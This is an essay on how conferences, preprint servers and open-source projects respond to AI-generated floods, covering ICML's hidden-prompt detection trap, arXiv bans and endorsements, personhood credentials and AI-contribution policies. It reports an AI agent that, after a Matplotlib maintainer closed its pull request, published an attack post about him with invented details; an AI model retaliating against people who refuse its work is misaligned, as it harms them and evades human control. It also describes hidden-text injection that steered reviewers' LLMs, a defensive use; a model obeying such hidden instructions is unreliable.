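*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a post by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), describes how the organisers then tried to detect LLM use. For each paper, they picked two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 they had built. They hid text in the PDF, where a human reader would not see it, instructing any LLM to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text. The organisers calculated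 a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even a single review under Policy A.

An ordinary detector could not match that. The figures imply that the conference had roughly 80,000 reviews. If half of them fell under Policy A, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% could have flagged up to 400 honest reviews.

The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews, and it removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the trap had caught more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors whom ICML had designated to review in connection with their own submissions. ICML rejected the 497 papers on whose behalf they were reviewing, about 2% of all submissions.

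This penalty also hit co-authors who had done nothing wrong. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that the conference might reject every paper by an author who neglected reviewing duties, regardless of merit. The threat gives research teams a reason to make sure their reviewer follows the rules, but a student may be unable to supervise a senior colleague. Enforcement also made more work for the people managing reviews, who had to look for replacements. The organisers expected some reviewers to stop responding after their own papers were rejected.

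The trap probably missed many violations. People knew about it for almost the whole reviewing period, and a reviewer could avoid it by removing the hidden text or rewriting the output. Models also didn't always follow the hidden instructions, though most of the leading ones did so more than 80% of the time in tests before the submission deadline. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the PDF to a model and paste in its answer. It may also stop working as models get better at ignoring instructions hidden in documents. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and it is notable mainly because these reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs at all.

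ICML punished reviewers for breaking a promise about how they would work. It could prove they had broken it without assessing their reviews, and it made no judgment about the reviews' quality. Some of the reviews it deleted may have been accurate and useful to the authors.

### A year's ban from arXiv

arXiv lets authors use AI but holds them responsible for the output. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what a model produced. 404 Media quotes his examples. They include references to papers that don't exist, a chatbot's offer to make further changes, and a note telling the author to replace illustrative data with real results. Dietterich's reasoning is that if the authors left in something so obvious, nobody can trust the rest of the paper.

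arXiv does not wait for moderators to notice these faults. According to CERN Courier (2026), it uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers that got through. The algorithm only selects papers for closer attention, and a suspension requires visible evidence. A false alarm therefore costs an honest author a delay, and the evidence gives an accused author something specific to answer. If the reference exists, the author can produce it.

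Under the announced rule, authors would have to get later papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv would take them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a less rigid policy to CERN Courier. He said suspended authors could ask for reinstatement, arXiv would require peer review in a number of cases, and the restriction typically ended after three peer-reviewed papers. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, points out that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X rather than on a formal page of arXiv's site. That is a poor way to publicise a rule that can bar a researcher from arXiv for a year.

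Co-authors normally share responsibility if they consented to being named. This could be harsh on someone who wrote one section by hand and trusted a colleague with the bibliography. arXiv makes an exception for collaborations with thousands of members, and leaves them to identify and discipline the person who submitted the paper. Sigurðsson also described several cases where outsiders had listed a whole collaboration as authors without telling its members.

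arXiv can enforce the rule only as far as it can inspect submissions. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research-integrity experts supported the ban but doubted anyone could police it at scale. Some faults are quick to find. A program can look up every reference in a database and pass any it can't find to a person, who must rule out typing errors and obscure books. But invented data in a plausible table may take an expert hours to expose. Sigurðsson said the main difficulty was testing and deploying tools, because they soon become outdated as AI changes and authors adapt.

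arXiv has also used a much broader measure. It stopped accepting unpublished review papers, which summarise other research, in computer science because so many contained LLM-generated text. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested this reasoning with two detection methods. LLM-generated text was indeed more common in review papers, but there were almost six times as many LLM-generated papers of other kinds. The ban could therefore address only about one in seven of the papers that worried arXiv, and it also excluded reviews that people had written themselves. The field of computers and society could lose half its papers.

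### Punishing AI use or punishing errors

A ban on AI writing punishes a researcher who reports a sound experiment, asks a model to improve her English and checks every sentence. It does not punish a colleague who writes without AI and cites three papers he has never looked up, one of which does not exist. A rule against invented references punishes only the colleague, which better serves readers who want to know whether they can rely on a paper.

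A rule against errors is also easier to apply fairly. The forum and the author can both look at the same missing reference, whereas an author accused because of a detector's score has little to contest except the score. The author could offer drafts or notes as evidence, but a model can produce those too. A forum that punishes errors does not have to decide how much editing turns a human text into an AI one, and its rule remains useful even if almost everyone writes with AI.

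But someone has to find the errors, and a maintainer may need hours to prove that a reported bug does not exist. A reliable test for AI use could reject a fabricated bug report before anyone read it. Authors can remove the easiest errors by running a reference checker. This helps by moving some of the checking from moderators to authors, but it does little against a flood of papers that have real references and contain nothing new, or against a flood of sound papers.

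Some forums have good reasons to regulate AI use itself, because they want a human to do the work whatever the quality of the result. ICML promised certain authors that reviewers would not give their papers to an LLM, and even an accurate AI-written review would break that promise. One of the policy changes that Hora and colleagues collected bars AI from tasks that are marked as easy and come with instructions. Projects generally set such tasks aside so that newcomers can learn, and even a correct patch from a model would defeat that purpose.

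A forum can also combine the two approaches, as ICLR did for its 2026 conference. It required disclosure of LLM use and threatened to reject papers if extensive use went undisclosed. It also prohibited false claims and fabricated data, whether or not anyone had used an LLM. This second rule protects readers even when the disclosure rule fails. The disclosure rule is harder to enforce because the conference has to establish both that a model wrote much of a paper and that the authors concealed it.

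These penalties work only if the forum can recognise the same person later. A year's ban matters to researchers who publish under their own names and need arXiv to reach their colleagues, but much less to someone who can open a new account.

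## Accounts, endorsements and proof of personhood

Forums try to recognise returning contributors in many ways, from a username to cryptographic proof that each account belongs to a different person. Stronger requirements make extra accounts more expensive for a flooder, but they usually also make it harder for an honest person whom nobody in the forum knows to take part. The table lists the main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

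| Requirement | What a flooder must do | What an honest outsider gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Registered account | Fill in a form, or have software do it | A few minutes, and the chance to make one quick contribution |
| Confirmed email address | Use disposable addresses | An address that can link activity on different sites |
| Researcher identifier | Register a new one, and fake a career if anyone checks | Separation between the submission and the rest of a career |
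| Voucher from a member | Persuade or pay one member | Time, and independence from people with contacts |
| Government identity | Borrow, buy or forge documents | Anonymity, and control of sensitive papers |
| Personhood credential | Recruit a real person for each account | The effort of enrolling, and the chance to start again under a new name |

### Accounts, addresses and documents

An account lets a forum record a person's submissions, warnings and bans, but it doesn't stop that person from opening ten more. AI can now solve many of the puzzles that websites use to keep software from registering. A confirmation email proves only that somebody can read messages at an address, and disposable-address services supply new addresses in seconds. Requiring university or company addresses shuts out retired researchers, people between jobs and most of the public.

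Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue that email addresses and phone numbers fail as proof of personhood because one person can get too many of them. They cite an estimate that the underground market in account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128 million a year in 2022. The market exists, but the wide range shows that its size is poorly known.

A researcher identifier is a number that stays with someone through changes of name and employer. The best known is ORCID, which SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, requires. Anyone can register for an ORCID number, so requiring one does not by itself keep flooders out. The record attached to the number is more informative when universities and publishers have added entries to it, because a flooder cannot easily get a university to confirm a job that doesn't exist. However, an amateur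 with a sound first paper has the same empty record as a newly registered flooder.

Government ID checks usually ask for a photograph of a passport or driving licence, often with a matching selfie. Adler and colleagues point out that AI can fake these pictures and that flooders can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. A forum may only need to know whether two accounts belong to the same person, but these checks also give it names and dates of birth that thieves can steal.

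### Endorsement at arXiv

In the 1980s, physics institutes mailed copies of new papers only to their friends. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that Harvard would send a single copy to Princeton or Berkeley but nothing to many other universities. arXiv opened this exchange to far more people in 1991, but it still relies heavily on reputation. Moderators look more closely at papers from new authors, while if an established author's earlier papers caused no trouble, they usually pass the next one after glancing at its title and abstract.

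People submitting to arXiv also need an endorsement before their first paper in a subject category. Many academics never noticed this rule, because arXiv used to automatically endorse people with an email address at a recognised university or research institute. On 21 January 2026 it stopped accepting an institutional address as sufficient. Jones (2026) reports, citing Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam who has a role at arXiv, that the change was meant to curb a rise in fraudulent submissions.

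arXiv's page for mathematicians, *Math Endorsement*, describes two ways in. Authors can still get automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. Everyone else needs a personal endorsement from an established author in the field. A doctoral student whose supervisor has already submitted one of their joint papers can therefore qualify without asking anyone. A student at the same university whose first paper is her own work has to find an endorser.

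An author who needs an endorsement to submit to arXiv starts a submission, receives a link by email and sends it to someone eligible to endorse her. arXiv suggests asking a thesis adviser or another acquaintance. If she has no one to ask, she can look up recent papers in her field, see which of their authors may endorse, and write to them, though arXiv discourages mass emails. One endorsement is enough for the category she is submitting to. The endorser should know her or look at the paper, but does not have to check whether it is correct. Moderators still decide whether to post it.

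A flooder who once needed only a university email address to submit to arXiv must now persuade or pay an established author, or add one as a co-author and have that person submit. This is harder, but a business that sells papers needs to do it only once per field for each submitter. arXiv can revoke an endorsement and bar people from endorsing, which gives endorsers a reason to be careful.

Submissions to arXiv reached a record nine months after the stricter rule, so the rule did not stop overall growth. It may still have stopped many fraudulent newcomers, because established authors could have produced most of the increase. arXiv could check this by comparing the number of first-time submitters, and the share of their papers that moderators rejected, before and after January 2026.

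The rule makes submission harder for people without contacts. In a *Public ML Community Post*, someone with a paper on testing AI for financial decisions asks strangers on a machine-learning forum for an endorsement and offers them the draft, code and data. In the self-published *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv to accommodate a disability and proposing a provisional route in which arXiv would review the paper itself. According to the researcher, arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. The proposed route would help people who have sound work but no endorser, but arXiv would have to take back some of the reading.

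Endorsers may also receive more requests than they can read. Monperrus, who publishes conditions for endorsement, asks for the full draft and runs it through an AI review because reading every paper in depth takes too long. A newcomer who knows nobody in the field may therefore depend on a stranger's AI review, and another endorser may apply quite different conditions.

### Vouching for programmers

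Mitchell Hashimoto, the founder of the terminal program Ghostty, tried weaker rules before he asked for contributors to be vouched for. According to RedMonk, he required contributors to disclose AI help from August 2025, and in late January 2026 he restricted AI-assisted contributions from outsiders to issues the project had already accepted. In February he released Vouch, a tool that lets any project keep a list of trusted contributors. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded 3,024 stars for it within 11 days, which shows a lot of interest but doesn't measure how many projects adopted it.

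*Vouch* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hashimoto's explanation of how the Vouch tool works. People nobody has vouched for cannot contribute to a project that uses it. An existing contributor can vouch for someone by commenting on an issue or discussion, and can also "denounce" a person, which blocks them. Each project sets its own standards for vouching and denouncing.

Vouch stores the names in a text file. Projects can combine their lists and check whether others already trust a newcomer, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. A programmer vouched for by one project may then avoid starting again in the next. In *Show HN*, rosslazer describes a program that collects the public lists from GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to vouchers from projects with many stars. The developer's next step was to let projects use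 these scores to approve people automatically.

Shared lists save work, but they also spread mistakes. Suppose 20 projects each have an independent 2% chance of wrongly vouching for a particular flooder. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

If every project accepts a voucher from any of the others, the flooder gets into all 20. Requiring vouchers from two projects would reduce the chance of this to about 6%, but honest newcomers would also have to persuade two sets of maintainers. Denunciations add up likewise, so a project that blocks anyone on any of 20 lists will shut out far more people by mistake than one that relies on its own judgment.

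Giving more weight to popular projects makes it harder to gain trust through a fake project with no users. It also favours people who work on famous software over those who have maintained something small and useful for years.

### One person per account, without a name

A personhood credential proves digitally that an account belongs to one real person without revealing who that person is. Adler and colleagues set two main requirements. The issuer, which could be a government or another trusted organisation, must give each person at most one credential. The credential must also prevent the issuer and the sites that accept it from tracing what the person does with it, even if they share their records.

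To get one, a person has to do something that AI cannot do online, such as appear at an office or present a document that required an earlier visit to one. The credential then sits on the person's phone or computer. In a common design, it contains a secret number and produces a different pseudonym for each site:

pseudonym = one-way function of (secret number, name of the site).

A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so a site cannot work out the secret number from the pseudonym. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can refuse them a second account. They get a different pseudonym on another site, and nobody can tell that the two belong to the same person.

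The site also has to verify that the secret number comes from a genuine credential. The person's device supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that an issuer certified the number behind the pseudonym and reveals nothing else. The issuer can certify the number without seeing it, so it would not recognise the pseudonyms even if a site handed over its full list.

This would make a rate limit much harder to evade. Someone who wanted to send 40 items a week under a cap of two would need 19 other people with credentials, whereas 19 extra email accounts might take less than an hour to set up. The forum could also block a pseudonym and prevent that person from returning under a new one. Mistaken bans would do more harm, because an honest person could not open another account, so the forum would need a good way to hear appeals.

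Adler and colleagues do not want a single organisation to control who can take part online, so they favour several issuers. One person could then hold several credentials:

most accounts per person = issuers the forum accepts × accounts allowed per credential.

If a forum accepted credentials from five issuers and allowed one account per credential and two submissions a month per account, a person with credentials from all five could make ten submissions a month. Their submissions would still be limited, though at five times the intended cap.

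People can also lend or sell access to their credentials. Adler and colleagues propose expiry dates or regular re-checks to make this harder, and a limit on accounts leaves each person with little to sell. The industry campaign against net neutrality paid about 50 cents for each of its 8.5 million comments. Paying 8.5 million credential holders $5 each would have cost $42.5 million, and millions of people would have known about the scheme. But a credential does not contain a name, so each holder could still have signed a comment with somebody else's name.

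When Adler and colleagues wrote, the Canadian province of British Columbia already offered a Person Credential, and the European Union was planning digital identity wallets with related privacy features, which EU law requires member states to provide by the end of 2026. World ID, probably the best-known attempt to give each human a single digital identity, scans people's irises. It opened in the United States in 2025. One organisation runs it, which is close to the concentration of power that Adler and colleagues want to avoid. arXiv, curl and Ghostty still use older checks, so their experience doesn't show how credentials would perform against a flood.

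### A real person can still send unread text

None of these requirements shows that a person wrote a submission or understands it. Someone with a personhood credential can verify an account and then let an AI agent use the account. Adler and colleagues regard some delegation as a benefit, because people could use credentials to show that an agent is working for a real person.

ICML, the machine-learning conference, knew who its reviewers were, and they had promised not to use LLMs. But 506 of them submitted reviews containing phrases from the conference's hidden instructions. An arXiv endorser confirms that an author belongs in a field but doesn't confirm that the author wrote the paper. A software project can vouch for a programmer who has submitted careful fixes, and the next day the programmer can start sending AI output without reading it. The project can withdraw its approval only after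 somebody has read enough of the new work to notice.

Even the strictest identity check would also let through a flood of correct reports from 200 real security researchers.

### When 136 wikis required accounts

The good contributions that identity requirements prevent are hard to count, because people who give up at a registration form usually leave no record. The best causal evidence comes from wikis, which are websites that readers can edit. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom, on subjects from video games to food. All had let people edit without an account until an administrator made accounts compulsory. The software enforced the change at once, and Hill and Shaw found no sign that anyone had announced it beforehand when they searched a random tenth of the wikis.

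They compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after it. For each wiki, the model fitted a curve to its growth or decline and estimated the sudden jump at the moment of the change:

logarithm of the expected weekly count = the wiki's usual level + its trend + jump after accounts became compulsory.

Because this compares each wiki with itself, lasting differences between wikis in size or subject cannot explain the result. Hill and Shaw treated an edit as low quality if another user later undid it completely. For a stricter measure of quality, they multiplied the number of words in each edit by the number of later versions in which those words survived, up to seven. The table gives the estimates for a typical wiki.

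| Weekly figure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that others undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Words × later versions survived | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The requirement stopped most of the vandalism and other bad edits. But the typical wiki lost 208 good edits and 34 bad ones a week, or about six good edits for each bad one. A corrected comma counts as much as a new paragraph in the total of good edits, but the stricter measure fell even further, so trivial edits do not explain the loss.

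People who already had accounts also made 37% fewer good edits, although they did not have to register again. Hill and Shaw suggest that visitors' contributions, even poor ones, prompt regular members to improve a page. Some of the fall is probably because there was less vandalism to undo, since undoing vandalism counts as an edit. But bad edits fell by only 34 a week, so this can explain at most about a sixth of the 208 missing good edits.

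The study's main weakness is that administrators chose when to make the change. If they acted during a burst of vandalism or a quarrel, activity might have fallen soon afterwards anyway, and the fitted curve may not have fully corrected for that. Hill and Shaw used no comparison group because they thought wikis that kept open editing probably differed from the others in ways they could not observe. Results also varied a lot between wikis. Good edits fell on 86 and rose on 50, and more wikis lost new editors than gained them, despite the higher average.

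*Research:Value of IP Editing* describes an experiment on Wikipedia that asked unregistered editors to register before editing but let them decline. This brought in 200% more registrations than asking them afterwards, but overall productivity fell by 25%, a loss that a forum would miss if it counted only new accounts. Making the option to continue without an account more visible reduced the loss to 15%.

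A wiki edit can take seconds, so even a short registration form may put people off. Someone who has spent months on a paper is less likely to give up over registration, though finding an endorser can take much longer than registering. A flooded forum also differs from a wiki in that many of its good submissions already go unread.

Suppose the group with 40 reading hours, 60 genuine submissions and 200 poor ones experienced the same percentage changes as the wikis. It would lose 20 genuine submissions, leaving about 40, and receive about 46 poor ones. It could then read all 40 genuine submissions, compared with 13 before. But the 77% reduction came from wikis that changed their rules by September 2012, when people usually had to open accounts themselves. The extra step would hardly slow a flooder with a capable AI agent. If the number of poor submissions stayed at 200, the group would still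 read only 13 genuine ones, and losing the other 20 would have brought no benefit.

### Anonymity and accountability

Hill and Shaw review earlier research that gives reasons to expect better debate when people have stable names. People with stable names can build reputations, learn to trust each other and face consequences for breaking the rules, while anonymity can encourage spam and abuse. Sigurðsson describes a similar effect at arXiv, where early users knew that colleagues would remember a bad paper. Hill and Shaw found no sign that accounts increased cooperation, but they measured only eight weeks after the change, and reputations may take longer to develop.

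A stable name can be a pseudonym. A maintainer who has accepted 20 good patches from one pseudonym has reason to trust the next patch without knowing who sent it. Registering under a pseudonym can also be more private than having no account. The Signpost (2021) explained that Wikipedia published the IP addresses of people who edited without an account, which can reveal roughly where they were or which organisation's network they used.

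A legal name adds consequences outside the forum, such as a lawsuit or damage to a career. These may deter a careless professor, but they also deter an engineer who wants to tell a regulator that her employer falsified the safety tests on its gas heaters. She could lose her job if the docket published her verified name, and in some countries a critic of the government could be jailed. Adler and colleagues warn that institutions overwhelmed by AI deception may adopt identity systems that link people's legal names to everything they do online.

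A personhood credential would let the engineer comment once without giving her name. Her claim deserves attention because she worked for the company, but the credential would not show that. She could add a separate credential from her employer, but if only six people carried out the tests, the company could probably guess who had used it. Documents that agency staff could check would support her claim better, though they might identify her too. The personhood credential also would not hide her writing style or stop a website from recognising her browser.

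The choice of issuer matters for the same reason. Someone who fears the government may not trust a government-issued credential, whatever its mathematical guarantees, and may worry that officials will force websites to hand over their records. Having several issuers would help, provided at least one accepted people without a passport or fixed address.

Peer review offers a less technical compromise. An editor knows who the reviewers are and can stop inviting a bad one, but usually does not tell authors their names. An agency could similarly let one official verify a whistleblower's job and publish her evidence without her name. She would have to trust that official, and a leak or a court order could still expose her. Checking thousands of people this way would take a lot of staff time, so an agency would probably have to reserve these checks for claims whose credibility depends on who makes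 them. The agency does not need an author's name to check a calculation that anyone can repeat.

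## Separate channels for people and for automated work

Some forums sort submissions by kind as well as by sender, because they may not want everything in the same queue even when they know who sent it. A software project can allow AI in code but not in discussion, or reserve certain tasks for people. A preprint server can turn away papers of a certain type until a journal has reviewed them. Sorting protects readers' time without banning AI completely, but only if senders use the right channel and somebody reads what arrives there.

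### Stricter about discussion than code

In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) compared the AI rules of 209 open-source projects, 42 of which ban AI contributions. They noticed that projects with relaxed rules on AI-written code were often strictest about the text of bug reports. NumPy and SciPy, two Python libraries for numerical and scientific work, accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but forbid AI-written issue descriptions. Matplotlib, SymPy, Jellyfin, searxng and Zulip do the same.

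Some projects accept AI-generated code but restrict AI-generated reports and messages, mainly because they can test code. A report of a bug that doesn't exist looks the same as a real one until somebody has spent time trying to reproduce it. Projects also want to talk to the person who sent the work. If a model writes the code, the description and the replies to reviewers, the contributor is only a go-between for the maintainer and the model. Of the 34 projects that Robles and German classed as regulating AI rather than banning or simply allowing it, 14 raised this concern. Palaeoverse's *AI policy* lets contributors generate code but requires a human to open the pull request, talk to the maintainers and write any documentation that users will see.

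Stricter rules for reports are less common than the examples suggest. In the larger set of policies Hora and colleagues studied, bans on AI in reports were no more common than bans on AI in code. Robles and German chose their projects for variety and warn against using them to estimate how common a rule is.

A bug report can also include a reproducer, a short program or list of steps that triggers the fault. A maintainer can run it without trusting the description. A project that required one from everybody would have less need to ask who wrote the description. The requirement would not help with feature requests, which give a maintainer nothing to run. It would suit people who struggle to write in English, though some projects already accommodate them. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* lets contributors use AI to translate or proofread their comments if the result stays close to their original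 wording.

NLnet Labs, which develops software for the internet's domain name system, has the opposite policy. People must write all code and documentation themselves, but they may report vulnerabilities they found with an LLM, provided they verify the flaw and disclose the tool. They may even attach a fix the model suggested, to help the team locate the flaw. This is reasonable for a team that may have to maintain code for years but needs a report only until it has fixed the flaw.

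### Tasks kept for newcomers

Many projects label some easy tasks "good first issue" and leave them for newcomers, who use them to learn how to build the software, make a change and respond to reviewers. *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (Baeder, 2025) added a ban on AI for these tasks to the rules of LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers. Baeder explained that the tasks are supposed to help people get to know the code, so using AI to fix them makes no sense.

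LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* bans the use of AI tools on newcomers' tasks, even by experienced contributors. For other work, they may use any tool if they review the output and can answer questions about it. Robles and German found six projects, including Firefox, that protect newcomers' tasks. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* also rejects AI-generated comments on those tasks.

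The programming language Zig bans AI contributions for a related reason. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026) points out that a maintainer could often make a change faster than help a newcomer finish it. Zig's maintainers help anyway, because most of a contributor's value comes later. Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, calls this "contributor poker", after the advice to play the person and not the cards. One of his examples is Frank Denis, whose contributions to Zig's cryptography code he considers invaluable.

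The bet can be written as

expected gain in time = chance the newcomer stays × time they later save − extra time spent on their first change.

Suppose one newcomer in 20 stays and eventually saves the project 200 hours, while helping each newcomer takes three extra hours. The project gains an average of seven hours per newcomer. If four of every five first pull requests start coming from people who will never return, only one sender in 100 stays, and the project loses an average of one hour on each. The maintainers would then do better to stop helping newcomers unless they could tell the two groups apart.

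Cro says, without giving counts, that most AI contributions to Zig were bad. Some did not compile, some first pull requests ran to 10,000 lines, and some contributors denied using an LLM while repeating its mistakes in their replies. He accepts that a good contributor could use an LLM, but thinks it is irrational to bet on an LLM user when plenty of other newcomers carry less risk. That reasoning depends on Zig having more willing contributors than it can help. A small project with two pull requests a month might gain more from a careful AI user than it risks.

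Zig may also lose some useful code because of the ban, although the best-known example is disputed. Bun, a system for running JavaScript, keeps its own version of Zig, in which it made compilation four times faster. Because of the ban, it doesn't plan to offer the change to Zig. But Willison (2026) also links to a Zig contributor who explained that the project would have refused the patch anyway because it affects the design of the language.

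In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, Jake asked fellow maintainers whether first-time contributors should have to write their own code. He was tired of pull requests from people who had just given an issue to a coding agent, and felt that reviewing them amounted to prompting the model himself. Another participant quoted a similar rule from mypy, a tool for checking Python code. The mypy project closes newcomers' pull requests if they are mostly LLM-generated.

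Others worried about whom the rule would shut out. One maintainer argued that some of SciPy's most valuable contributors appear only once. These people package SciPy for a Linux distribution or maintain a library that depends on it, fix a real problem, and move on. They might finish a fix with AI before reading SciPy's rules and then have to redo it. Another participant said that AI can help newcomers find their way around the code. A participant also posted a draft list of contributors' duties, which began with "Communicate as a Human", and disclosed that AI had written a significant part of it.

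An older objection to reserving tasks for newcomers is that users have to live with a fault while the project waits for a suitable beginner to fix it. In *Issues With First Timer Issues*, McQuaid argues that leaving defects in place on purpose does not make the software better for its users. LLVM and Matplotlib partly avoid this problem by choosing tasks that aren't urgent. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many newcomers stay, which a project could measure by checking how many are still contributing a year after completing one of these tasks.

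### A refused change at Matplotlib

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a pull request for one of these tasks at Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the issue described a possible minor speed improvement and was labeled "Good first issue". The account's website identified it as an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people leave an AI agent working with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the issue was for human contributors.

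In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent then searched for information about him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, with some invented details. It later posted an apology and kept sending changes to other projects. Shambaugh thought that probably nobody had told it to attack him. He worried less about his own case than about a similar attack on someone with more to hide, or an employer's AI tool finding the post and treating it as true.

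The agent's post argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever or whatever wrote it. That argument has some force for most bugs, since users benefit from a fix regardless of its author. But Matplotlib had left this improvement undone so that a person could learn by making it. Shambaugh replied on the pull request that speed was only one of the project's goals, along with trust, the work of reviewing code, and bringing new programmers into open source. He also wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does.

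The rule was easy to enforce because the account was openly automated. A person who pasted the same code from a chatbot could have taken the task unnoticed. Reserving tasks therefore relies on honesty, just as asking for disclosure does. Labeling tasks for beginners can even attract poor AI submissions, as happened at Stacklok in less than a day.

Matplotlib's guide now bars outside agents from opening issues or pull requests and from commenting. The project also gives human newcomers their own chat room, where core developers answer questions and look over changes before formal review, and a monthly meeting. This takes developers' time, but it gives newcomers people to learn from, which a label on a task cannot do by itself.

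### AI-found bugs at the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel project has moved most AI-found bugs off its private security list, because keeping reports private made the problem of duplicate reports worse. Linus Torvalds, quoted by Slashdot, explained that reporters could not see each other's messages. Developers spent their time forwarding reports or replying that somebody had fixed the bug weeks before.

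Torvalds proposed that the kernel treat any bug found with ordinary AI tools as public, because anyone else with the same tools could find it. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that this was "only 99.9% true". He had seen up to three reports of the same issue within two days, but he had also used such tools to find bugs nobody else had, and he knew that skill and luck mattered. He wanted an exception for people whose work others were unlikely to have repeated, which was difficult because most reporters already believed they had done something exceptional.

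The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* document tells people to treat a bug as public if AI helped them find it, even if they have good reasons to think it is still secret. They should describe the bug openly but withhold the reproducer, mentioning that they have one so that maintainers can ask for it privately. The private list is for urgent flaws that an attacker could easily exploit on a properly configured system.

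Public reporting should reduce duplicates, because a second reporter can search for the first report, and it lets more developers help with the fix. It is riskiest for a flaw that only one person has found. Duplicate reports are good evidence that many AI-found bugs are not secret, but a bug reported only once may have been secret until then. Keeping the reproducer private gives some protection, though perhaps not much, since AI tools can often generate one, according to the same document.

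The rule also gives people who want their reports handled privately a reason to hide AI use. curl avoids this by sorting reports by severity, so it doesn't need to know how anyone found the bug. But reporters can misjudge severity, and the kernel team says most reports to its private list describe ordinary bugs.

Reports of AI-found bugs in the kernel still go to the people who maintain the affected code, but they must be short, in plain text and backed by a tested reproducer, or developers may ignore them. The kernel's documentation also discourages reports about code that has a single maintainer and that nobody has touched for over a year, since it probably has almost no users. Tarreau noticed that AI tools mostly follow instructions in the documentation, so clear rules may improve even reports from people who never read them.

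### Reviews and opinions at arXiv

arXiv's computer science section has separated papers by type since 31 October 2025. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that both review articles and position papers, which argue for a view, must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. The archive was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. According to The Decoder, many were little more than annotated bibliographies, and authors who don't supply proof of acceptance will probably have their papers rejected.

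arXiv never officially accepted these papers, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion, when there were few and most were good. The new practice saves moderators from judging each one, which is hard to do quickly because a model can produce a fluent summary of 100 papers without saying anything useful about them. But Antoniak found far more machine-written material among other kinds of paper, so the practice catches only a small part of it.

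Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected that the rule would most hurt people with the fewest resources. In a Decrypt article that MEXC republished, he says that young people, people without much computing power and people at institutions with little publishing experience write a disproportionate share of these papers. He gives no figures there, but the pattern is plausible because someone who cannot afford to train a large model can still read widely and write a good survey or argue for a policy.

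Authors can still send such papers to a journal, where reviewers will probably read them more closely than an arXiv moderator would. Journal review can take months, so a position paper about a bill may appear after the vote. The rule also shifts the work of reading these papers to peer reviewers, who are short of time too. Authors who want to publish sooner need another archive. The Stanford Digital Repository responded by inviting Stanford authors to post these papers there and get a permanent identifier at once, but Casper was worried about authors whose institutions may offer nothing similar.

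### Papers about AI at SocArXiv

SocArXiv, the social science preprint server, sorted papers by subject instead. After receiving record submissions and many AI-generated papers, it began requiring ORCID numbers from submitting authors and narrowed its scope to social science. It then paused submissions about AI for 90 days while a volunteer committee worked on a policy for AI-generated and AI-assisted work. The pause covered papers that tested or proposed AI models and papers that theorized about AI's future. It exempted papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed journal, and moderators could make exceptions for empirical research on AI in society, such as a study of how it affects workers.

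The server's stated aim was to make these papers quicker and easier to reject. A moderator can usually tell a paper's subject from its abstract, but deciding whether a model wrote it or whether it says anything new may take much longer. However, subject is a poor guide to whether a model wrote the paper. The pause would block a theory of AI that a sociologist wrote carefully without a model, while letting through a machine-written paper on housing.

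SocArXiv reduced the harm in two ways. Researchers with empirical studies could appeal by email with a short explanation, and everyone knew how long the pause would last. Someone with a paper on the future of AI could wait three months or post it elsewhere. arXiv's rule has no end date, and arXiv has said it may extend the practice to other fields if similar floods occur there.

### Conferences for AI authors

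Some organisers have built venues specifically for AI-written research. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system as the first author of each paper. AI systems also wrote the initial reviews, and human experts assessed the leading papers. These venues let people study what AI can do in research without taking reviewers from other conferences, and readers know in advance how the papers were produced.

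Getting people to read the papers afterwards is harder. A researcher who has used AI to produce an important result will usually want to publish it where colleagues already look. If most of the best work goes to ordinary journals, readers have less reason to visit the separate venue. Downloads would be a poor measure of interest because software downloads papers too. Better evidence of interest would be outside researchers repeating the experiments, correcting errors or building on the results.

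LLVM generally bans agents that act without human approval, but the project's council approved one bot that uses an LLM to help maintain a set of build files. The bot does a specific job that people in the project discussed and agreed to, while an unknown agent may send work that nobody in the project needs.

### Who reads the second queue?

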